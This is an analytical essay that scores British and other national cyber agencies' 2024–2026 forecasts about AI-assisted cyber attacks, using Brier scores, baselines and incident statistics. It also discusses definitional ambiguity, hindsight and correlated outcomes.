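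Suppose an experiment measured the share of working time that AI saves novices at each stage, and found this order: social engineering, tools, reconnaissance, exfiltration, lateral movement. The table would be right about seven pairs and wrong about two, since tools came out ahead of both reconnaissance and exfiltration. A common measure of agreement subtracts the wrong pairs from the right ones and divides by the total:

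(7 − 2) / 9 = 0.56

The measure runs from −1, for a completely reversed order, to 1, for a perfect match. A random order would get at least seven out of nine right one time in six, so that result is less impressive than it sounds. It would get all nine right only one time in 60.

The same method can test whether novices gain more than organised criminals at a given stage. Both groups' gains must be measured in the same unit, such as time saved, because there is no natural way to say whether doubling the number of phishing victims is a larger gain than halving the time it takes to write malware.

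### Warnings that change what happens

Hetherington and Dear point out that a warning can look more mistaken the better it works. If an agency calls an attack on hospitals "highly likely" and the hospitals then install updates that stop it, the forecast scores 0.72, as if the analysts had been badly wrong.

Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010), in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, argue that it is possible to measure whether warnings prevent the events they predict. Independent raters could sort forecasts into those that clearly influenced events, those that may have and those that clearly didn't. If warnings often prevent what they predict, events forecast in the first group should happen less often than predicted, while the other forecasts should be well calibrated. In a study of ten documents, they found no sign of a large effect.

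Counting attempted attacks as well as successful ones would also help, since software updates stop break-ins more often than they stop attempts. The RAND question excluded attacks that defenders blocked, so a successful defence would have counted as "no". Warnings are even less likely to affect forecasts about what AI can do in a test, because a warning to hospitals doesn't make a model less capable.

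### Few outcomes, and hindsight

Ten forecasts are too few to judge calibration. If ten independent events each have a 30% chance, between one and five of them will happen about 92% of the time. So if half of an agency's ten "unlikely" events happened, its forecasts could still have been well calibrated.

Forecasts about AI aren't independent either, because one big improvement in the models could make many of them come true together. Statisticians estimate the number of independent forecasts that a related group is worth as

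n / (1 + (n − 1) × correlation)

Ten forecasts whose outcomes have a correlation of 0.5 with each other provide less information than two independent forecasts. Scoring more agencies doesn't solve this if they all forecast the same development. A scorer should group related forecasts and avoid ranking agencies on small differences in score.

Hindsight is harder to remove. Someone who writes the criteria in December 2026 already knows about the attack frameworks and the laboratory tests, and can define "advanced" to make the NCSC's forecast right or wrong. Hindsight can also distort analysts' memories. Lehner and colleagues cite research in which political analysts remembered their forecasts as 10 to 15 percentage points closer to what had happened than they were.

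The best available way to score forecasts that have already fallen due is to apply both a strict and a loose definition and publish both results. If the agency does well under both, the choice of definition hardly matters. In future, agencies could avoid this ambiguity by publishing the scoring criteria with the forecast, as the RAND Forecasting Initiative did.

### Missed warnings and false alarms

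The Brier score gives the same weight to errors in either direction. A 30% forecast for an event that happens and a 70% forecast for one that doesn't both score 0.49. For the food distributor, a missed warning could mean weeks without orders, while a false alarm might lead to a weekend of unnecessary updates.

Suppose a precaution costs £1 million and would prevent a £20 million loss from an attack. It is worth buying if the chance of an attack is above 5%. Ten companies face this choice, and one of them will be attacked. One agency tells each company that its chance of being attacked is 25%, and another says 3%.

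| | Agency that says 25% | Agency that says 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Average Brier score | 0.113 | 0.095 |
| What the companies do | All ten buy the precaution | None buys it |
| Total cost | £10 million | £20 million |

The true frequency was 10%, so both agencies were wrong. The agency with the lower forecast had the better Brier score, but its advice cost the companies more because only its forecast was wrongly below the 5% line.

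Agencies shouldn't exaggerate the probability of an attack, because readers have different thresholds for acting on it. An agency that inflates its probabilities to protect hospitals will mislead a small shop for which the same precaution isn't worth the money. Lehner and colleagues note that useful early warnings usually concern improbable events, and that warnings which describe the events as improbable are well calibrated if most of the events never happen. A scorer can publish the Brier score alongside the cost of acting on the forecasts at several thresholds, such as 5%, 20% and 50%, so that each reader can use the threshold closest to their own.

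## How well did the agencies do from 2024 to 2026?

By early December 2026, seven AI forecasts from Britain's NCSC were clear enough to score. Their average Brier score is 0.04, compared with 0.25 for someone who always says 50%. But most of them predicted that attackers would keep doing something they had already begun. Nobody can score the agency's most prominent forecast, that AI would increase the volume and impact of cyber attacks, because official statistics don't separate AI's effect from other changes. Other agencies published almost no forecasts with both a probability and a date.

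### Fifteen forecasts

In this table, "true" means the event happened and "false" means it didn't, even if the agency had called it unlikely. "True already" means it happened before the due date. The scores use the midpoint of each British range.

| Agency and date | Forecast | Probability | Due | Verdict | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK, Jan 2024 | AI will "almost certainly" increase the volume of attacks | 95% or more | 24 Jan 2026 | Unresolvable | |
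| UK, Jan 2024 | AI will "almost certainly" heighten their impact | 95% or more | 24 Jan 2026 | Unresolvable | |
| UK, Jan 2024 | Better access through AI will "likely" contribute to ransomware | 55 to 75% | 24 Jan 2026 | True | 0.12 |
| UK, Jan 2024 | AI will "highly likely" help attackers pick out valuable data | 80 to 90% | 24 Jan 2026 | True | 0.02 |
| UK, Jan 2024 | "Almost certain" that capable groups will sell AI tools | 95% or more | No clear date; scored at 24 Jan 2026 | True | 0.001 |
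| UK, Jan 2024 | Convincing AI deception of victims will "highly likely" increase | 80 to 90% | 24 Jan 2026 | True | 0.02 |
| UK, Jan 2024 | More advanced uses "unlikely" before 2025 | 25 to 35% | 31 Dec 2024 | False | 0.09 |
| Germany, Apr 2024 | AI not likely to be able to compromise any chosen network by itself soon | No range | None | Unresolvable | |
| UK, May 2025 | Fully automated, advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027" | 25 to 35% | 31 Dec 2027 at the latest | Open | |
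| UK, May 2025 | AI will "almost certainly" make attackers better at exploiting known vulnerabilities | 95% or more | 31 Dec 2027 at the latest | True already | 0.001 |
| UK, May 2025 | AI will "highly likely" improve zero-day work by skilled attackers who can adapt or build models | 80 to 90% | 31 Dec 2027 at the latest | Open | |
| UK, May 2025 | Skilled criminals will "highly likely" work around safeguards to offer AI tools "as a service" | 80 to 90% | 31 Dec 2027 at the latest | True already | 0.02 |
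| Canada, Jan 2026 | Ransomware will remain a significant threat | None | Jan 2028 | Open | |
| US, Mar 2026 | AI will increasingly shape cyber operations | None | None | Unresolvable | |
| Five Eyes, Jun 2026 | "The timeline is not years, it is months" | None | None | Unresolvable | |

Canada's Cyber Centre also used probability words about AI, but either for things attackers were already doing or without a deadline.

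Criminals sent more polished, AI-assisted phishing, although nobody has shown that it fools more people. The forecast about fully automated attacks is unresolved if it requires a hostile actor and a defended victim. For known vulnerabilities, the NCSC itself said the attack frameworks of autumn 2026 gave attackers an "uplift in capability". The zero-day forecast is unresolved because no public case shows a skilled attacker using a specially adapted model to find a zero-day.

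The NCSC thought more advanced uses of AI were unlikely before 2025, and these are the only event scored as not having happened. No public case from 2024 clearly qualifies. LameHug, the malware that called a language model, did not appear until July 2025.

### Did attacks become more frequent or more damaging?

The British incident figures cover years ending on 31 August. The 2023 and 2024 figures come from NCSC's *Annual Review 2024* (2024), the 2025 figures from Infosecurity Magazine's *UK* (2025), and the 2026 figures from Constantin.

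| Year to 31 August | Reports received | Cases needing support | Nationally significant | Share of supported cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2,005 | 371 | 62 | 17% |
| 2024 | 1,957 | 430 | 89 | 21% |
| 2025 | 1,727 | 429 | 204 | 48% |
| 2026 | 1,831 | 337 | 80 | 24% |

Reports fell by 14% between the last full year before the January 2024 forecast and the year to August 2025, the last full year within the forecast period. Over the same interval, cases needing support rose by 16% and nationally significant incidents more than tripled. Whether the volume of attacks rose or fell therefore depends on the measure, but their impact seems to have increased. In the following year, however, nationally significant incidents fell by 61%, to slightly below their 2024 level.

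A change in definitions could produce swings like these. The categories don't seem to have changed between 2024 and 2025, since Infosecurity Magazine compared the two counts directly and explained that "nationally significant" covers the top three categories of attack. Neither Constantin nor Martin reported a change in 2026 or explained why the count fell. The NCSC may have rated similar incidents differently, or there may have been fewer serious ones.

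Attackers were still targeting essential services. According to RUSI, Horne said that the NCSC had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its supporting ecosystem in the year to May 2026. That period overlaps with most of the review's year, so the agency must have rated many infrastructure incidents as less than nationally significant.

Nationally significant incidents also come in clusters. In the year to August 2024, two zero-days in widely used network equipment led to six of the 89 incidents. If incidents were independent, chance would typically move a count of that size by about 9, the square root of 89. Chance could therefore explain the fall from 89 to 80 between 2024 and 2026, but not a rise to 204. A few flaws in popular products could explain part of that rise even if attackers got no help from AI.

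Changes in how an agency collects data can be just as misleading. The NCSC received 1,226 reports in the year to August 2022 and 2,005 in the next, a 64% rise. NCSC staff attributed the rise to a change in data collection and warned against comparing the total with earlier years. Without that explanation, the rise could be mistaken for an effect of AI, because ChatGPT came out in the same year.

Counts of incidents are also a poor measure of impact. The carmaker Jaguar Land Rover reported direct costs of about £196 million from a 2025 attack on it, according to Constantin, but that attack adds only one to the count. An attack on Poland's energy grid in December 2025 could have cut power to 500,000 people if it had worked. A measure based on harm would depend heavily on whether one or two such attacks succeeded.

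### Can any of the change be credited to AI?

In 2024 the NCSC said that a rise in the volume, complexity and impact of attacks would be the sign that attackers had harnessed AI. This test gives the wrong answer when applied to nationally significant incidents, because it implies that attackers harnessed AI in 2025 and then largely stopped in 2026, just as agencies were documenting far more AI-assisted attacks.

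British officials didn't attribute the 2025 rise to AI either. According to TechRepublic's *‘A Call to Arms’ as UK Faces 50% Surge in Major Cyberattacks*, they blamed the country's growing dependence on digital systems and a sharp increase in ransomware. The agency did describe AI use that year, and the law firm Alston & Bird summarised its examples as fully automated campaigns of targeted phishing, the takeover of cloud-based language models, and the automation of some stages of attacks. Nobody could calculate from these examples how many of the 204 incidents AI caused.

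A falling count doesn't refute the forecast, because the forecast compares the world with AI to one without it. Suppose AI increases attacks by 10% while better defences and police work reduce them by 20%:

1.10 × 0.80 = 0.88

The count falls by 12%, even though AI has done exactly what the agency predicted.

Canada's figures have a different weakness. CSE's *Communications Security Establishment Annual Report 2025-2026* (2026) reports 3,216 incidents for the year to March 2026. The Cyber Centre discovered 2,282 of them, or 71%, and victims reported the other 934. If the centre gets better at finding intruders, perhaps by using AI, its total will rise even if attackers do nothing new.

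New Zealand's latest figures look more like an effect of AI. NCSC NZ's *Cyber security incidents hit highest level in two years* (2026) reports 1,694 incidents for July to September 2026, up 50% from the previous quarter. The number that might be nationally significant rose from 92 to 179. The timing roughly fits the rise in AI-assisted attacks that the British agency dated to September.

But the third quarter of 2024 was at least as busy, and attackers had much weaker AI then. Catriona Robinson, a deputy head of the New Zealand agency, said AI was letting attackers find and exploit vulnerabilities at unprecedented speed. However, the largest category of incidents was phishing and credential theft, with 511 cases. Reports rose in every category, so New Zealanders may also have become more willing to report incidents.

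Comparing direct losses across only two quarters can be misleading. Losses more than doubled from the second quarter to the third, to NZ$5.9 million, but the second quarter was unusually quiet, and losses had only returned to about their usual level. They had been NZ$5.6 million in the first quarter, according to NCSC NZ's *Quarter One sees significant cyber incidents* (2026), and even that was below the average of the previous two years.

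Complaints to the FBI rose by 17% in 2025, but only 2.2% of that year's complaints mentioned AI. None of these series includes a comparison group without access to AI, so their rises and falls can't establish how much AI helped attackers.

### Ransomware

In January 2024, NCSC analysts judged that AI would improve criminals' access to networks, and that this would "likely" contribute to the global ransomware threat over the next two years. In its press release, the NCSC wrote more firmly that AI "is expected to increase" that threat, which suggests a measurable rise.

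British reports of ransomware rose 7%, from 297 in the year to August 2023 to 317 in the next. The NCSC's team managed 20 of the resulting incidents and rated 13 nationally significant. In the year to August 2025, ransomware accounted for most of the 18 "highly significant" incidents, the second-highest category, according to the news site DIGIT. Canada's Cyber Centre had recorded average growth in ransomware of 26% a year since 2021, before capable chatbots existed. Hardly any ransomware complaints to the FBI in 2025 mentioned AI.

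Governments were also attacking the gangs. In 2024 British and allied police took control of the infrastructure of LockBit, which British officials considered the world's leading ransomware group. Canada's signals intelligence agency, CSE, disabled another group responsible for more than 25 incidents in Canada. Operations like these could hide a substantial effect of AI, while the arrival of new gangs to replace the disrupted ones could be mistaken for an AI effect.

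Counts of early warnings to victims don't fill the gap in the evidence. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security sent 336 warnings in 2024 to organisations that seemed about to be hit by ransomware, but CSE reports 67 in the year to March 2026. Ransomware may have become rarer, or the centre may have lost a good source of information about intruders. In Britain, individual notifications of all kinds more than doubled to 542 in the year to August 2024, and nearly half were about early signs of ransomware.

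The table counts the forecast as true because "contribute" requires little, and the extortion campaign that Anthropic reported in August 2025 is enough. The criminal didn't encrypt anything, but the NCSC's 2024 review included this kind of extortion in its discussion of ransomware. If the forecast is read as requiring encryption, or a measurable increase in attacks, the verdict becomes "unresolvable".

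### Sorting stolen data

AI can make a data theft more damaging after the break-in. Suppose the gang that attacked the food distributor copies a million documents. At one a minute, a person would need almost 17,000 hours to read them, or more than eight years of full-time work. Software that processes 1,000 a minute would finish in about 17 hours, and could list the contracts, medical records and embarrassing emails that the distributor would pay most to keep private.

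The NCSC forecast that AI was "highly likely" to let attackers identify valuable data. It also thought AI was "almost certain" to make attacks on Britain more damaging, because criminals could analyse stolen data faster and use it to train AI models.

The first forecast came true within the two years, as Ukraine's report on Russian operators and Anthropic's extortion case show. It was one of the agency's better ones because it described a use that had received much less attention than phishing.

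There is much less evidence for the second. British officials recorded 347 reports of data theft or extortion in the year to August 2024, up from 327, but these counts don't show whether the thieves used AI or whether victims paid more. There also seems to be no public case of criminals training a model on stolen data to improve later attacks. They may have had little need to, since general-purpose models became so capable.

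### AI tools for less skilled criminals

The NCSC's 2024 forecast that capable groups would sell AI hacking tools mostly described what was already happening, since criminal chatbots were on sale in 2023.

The May 2025 version was more specific. NCSC analysts thought it "highly likely" that skilled criminals would focus on getting around the safeguards on available AI models and on commercial tools for penetration testing (authorised attacks that look for weaknesses). They expected the criminals to offer the results "as a service", which would help novices.

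This anticipated much of what happened in autumn 2026, when attackers adopted security testers' frameworks and bought illegally resold access to AI models. The business model differed slightly from the forecast because, unlike resold access, a framework that anyone could download, such as Artex, wasn't a service in the ordinary sense.

It is less certain that novices benefited most. Sperisen and colleagues' finding is about what novices could do with AI agents, and the Artex control panels that researchers found don't show how skilled their owners were.

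The same assessment called it "almost certain" that companies selling hacking services to governments would add AI to their products. They probably have, since most software companies have done so, but hacking firms rarely publish what they sell.

### How far the score depends on choices

The average of 0.04 changes considerably with the definitions and the choice of forecasts:

| What the score includes | Forecasts | Average Brier score |
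|---|---|---|
| The seven scored in the table | 7 | 0.04 |
| Only those whose due date has passed | 5 | 0.05 |
| The seven, plus full automation counted as true because of laboratory tests | 8 | 0.10 |
| Those eight, plus volume and impact, with volume judged by cases needing support | 10 | 0.08 |
| The same ten, with volume judged by total reports | 10 | 0.17 |

The last two rows differ only in which British statistic is used to measure "volume". One uses the number of cases needing support, which rose from the year ending August 2023 to the year ending August 2025, so the forecast looks nearly perfect. The other uses total reports, which fell, so the same forecast is confident but wrong and scores 0.95. In both rows, "impact" counts as true because nationally significant incidents increased.

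Scoring forecasts before their due date also favours an agency that mostly gives high probabilities, because a forecast can come true early but can't fail until the due date passes. The second row therefore leaves out two successes from the May 2025 assessment.

The NCSC's seven forecasts do well against a simple baseline only because of one of them. The baseline assumes that present trends continue, giving 97.5% to anything already happening and 10% to anything new. Its average score is 0.12, which puts the NCSC's skill at about 66%. Almost all of that skill comes from the forecast about stolen data, which counts as new under the baseline. On the other six, the baseline does better, scoring 0.002 against the NCSC's 0.043, because the agency said "likely" or "highly likely" about some things that were already under way, while the baseline gave them 97.5%.

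If criminals were already sorting stolen data with AI in January 2024, which is quite possible, the rule does at least as well as the NCSC on all seven forecasts. This means the forecasts don't show whether the analysts are good or poor forecasters.

Seven outcomes is a small sample, and they are not independent, because all of them depend on how quickly one technology spread among criminals. With a correlation of 0.5 between them, the seven outcomes carry less information than two independent outcomes would.

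The fifteen forecasts are also a selection that spans the main topics. A full scoring would cover every forecast in each document, including safe ones that would improve the average, such as the NCSC's "remote chance" of everyone having access to AI for cyber defence by 2027. The verdicts were made in hindsight, without the check by two independent coders that Mandel and Barnes used.

### How the judgments changed between editions

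The NCSC has made nearly the same claim about AI at least five times. The 2023 wording comes from *NCSC 2023 annual review* (2024), a summary by the law firm Lewis Silkin.

| Publication | What AI does or will do | Probability word |
|---|---|---|
| Annual Review 2023 | Sharply increase the speed and scale of some attacks | Almost certainly |
| Assessment, January 2024 | Increase the volume and heighten the impact of attacks over two years | Almost certainly |
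| Annual Review 2024 | Many attackers "already using" it to increase volume and impact | None |
| Assessment, May 2025 | Increase the volume and impact of intrusions to 2027 | Highly likely |
| Annual Review 2026 | Increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency | Highly likely |

The agency's stated probability fell as the evidence became stronger. In 2023, when few attacks with AI were public, it gave its forecast a 95% or higher chance of being right, and in November 2026 it gave a similar claim 80 to 90%. The analysts may not have lost confidence, because the 2023 forecast was only about "some attacks" and so was easier to satisfy.

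Individual documents also use probability terms inconsistently. The May 2025 assessment uses "highly likely" for a rise in the volume and impact of intrusions, but its headline judgment is that AI will "almost certainly" make intrusions more effective, "leading to an increase in frequency and intensity" of threats. The 2026 review likewise combines "highly likely" with a statement, quoted by Constantin, that AI is "almost certain" to act as a force multiplier. Readers can't tell whether the analysts meant to distinguish these claims.

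The NCSC's Annual Review 2024 presented the January forecast as fact, saying that many states and criminals were already using AI to increase the volume and impact of attacks. The agency didn't measure AI's contribution, and its own total of reports had fallen by 2%. Attackers may well have been using AI for that purpose, but the agency didn't show that they had succeeded.

The NCSC also changed its view of defence. In the 2024 review, it wrote that the strategic advantage defenders had historically held was "diminishing". Two years later it forecast that the "structural advantage will remain with defenders". Both statements could be true, since an advantage can shrink without disappearing, but they leave unclear whether the NCSC thought the trend had reversed.

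Within two quarters, New Zealand's agency went from predicting AI's effect on the threat to describing it. In its report on the first quarter of 2026, it wrote that frontier AI models "will change" the threat to organisations. By November it was describing frontier AI as already "accelerating" the threat.

The NCSC presented its May 2025 assessment as building on the January 2024 one, but it didn't grade the earlier forecasts. No agency seems to have published a review of how its AI forecasts turned out. A page at the back of each new assessment would be enough to list the old forecasts, say how each turned out and explain any change in the probability word.

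### Forecasts that are still open

The NCSC's forecasts "by 2028" appear to be due on 3 November 2028, based on its phrase "within two years". The agencies published no criteria, so those below are proposals.

| Forecast | Probability | Proposed due date | True if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure | Highly likely | 3 Nov 2028 | Officials or the operator confirm the attack, and investigators find that the malware called an AI model or that AI wrote most of it |
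| China and Russia routinely use AI in cyber operations | Highly likely | 3 Nov 2028 | In four consecutive quarters, an AI company and a government independently report AI use in new operations by each country |
| Attackers use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure | Likely | 3 Nov 2028 | AI-assisted attackers break into at least ten British operators in three sectors this way within a year |
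| Fully automated, advanced attacks | Unlikely | 31 Dec 2027 | A hostile actor's AI breaks into a defended organisation by original methods, and nobody directs it after choosing the target |
| AI improves zero-day work by skilled attackers | Highly likely | 31 Dec 2027 | Investigators show that such an attacker used an adapted or purpose-built model to find a zero-day, then used it on a victim |
| Critical systems become more vulnerable if defences lag | Realistic possibility | 31 Dec 2027 | Authorised testers break into a larger share of systems than in 2025; void if operators install urgent updates faster |
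| An "unprecedented rise" in British incidents | None | 31 Aug 2027 | More than 430 cases need the NCSC's support in the year to that date |

Whether the ransomware forecast has come true depends heavily on what "AI-powered" means. If the term covers any malware written with a chatbot's help, the event may already have happened without anyone noticing. If the malware has to call a model while it runs, as LameHug did, investigators have a better chance of recognising it, but far fewer attacks will qualify.

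Detection also lowers the chance of a public "yes". Suppose the NCSC is right that the probability is 85%, exactly one such attack happens if any do, and investigators have a 30% chance of recognising and publicising it. The chance of a confirmed case is then

0.85 × 0.30 ≈ 26%

With five such attacks instead of one, each with an independent 30% chance, it rises to about 71%. A scorer should therefore record "can't tell" rather than "false" if ransomware hits critical infrastructure and nobody examines the malware for signs of AI.

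The forecast about China and Russia may already have been true when the NCSC published it. Google had already found groups linked to both countries using Gemini in 2023 and 2024. Under a loose definition of "routinely", the agency gave an 80 to 90% chance to something that had already happened. Requiring separate reports over a whole year makes the test harder, but such reports still can't show that AI helped either country achieve its "geopolitical goals", which was also part of the forecast.

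Horne gave no probability when he warned of a "real prospect" of an unprecedented rise in incidents "in the coming months", but his warning could be the soonest to be scored. The threshold of 430 is the most cases the NCSC supported in any of the four years to August 2026, and to pass it the NCSC would have to handle 28% more than in the latest year. Martin reported that the government had allocated £60 million to the first phase of Cyber Shield, a network of AI agents that will detect and block attacks. The agents could lower the count by stopping attacks before they become incidents, or raise it by finding intrusions that would otherwise have gone unreported.
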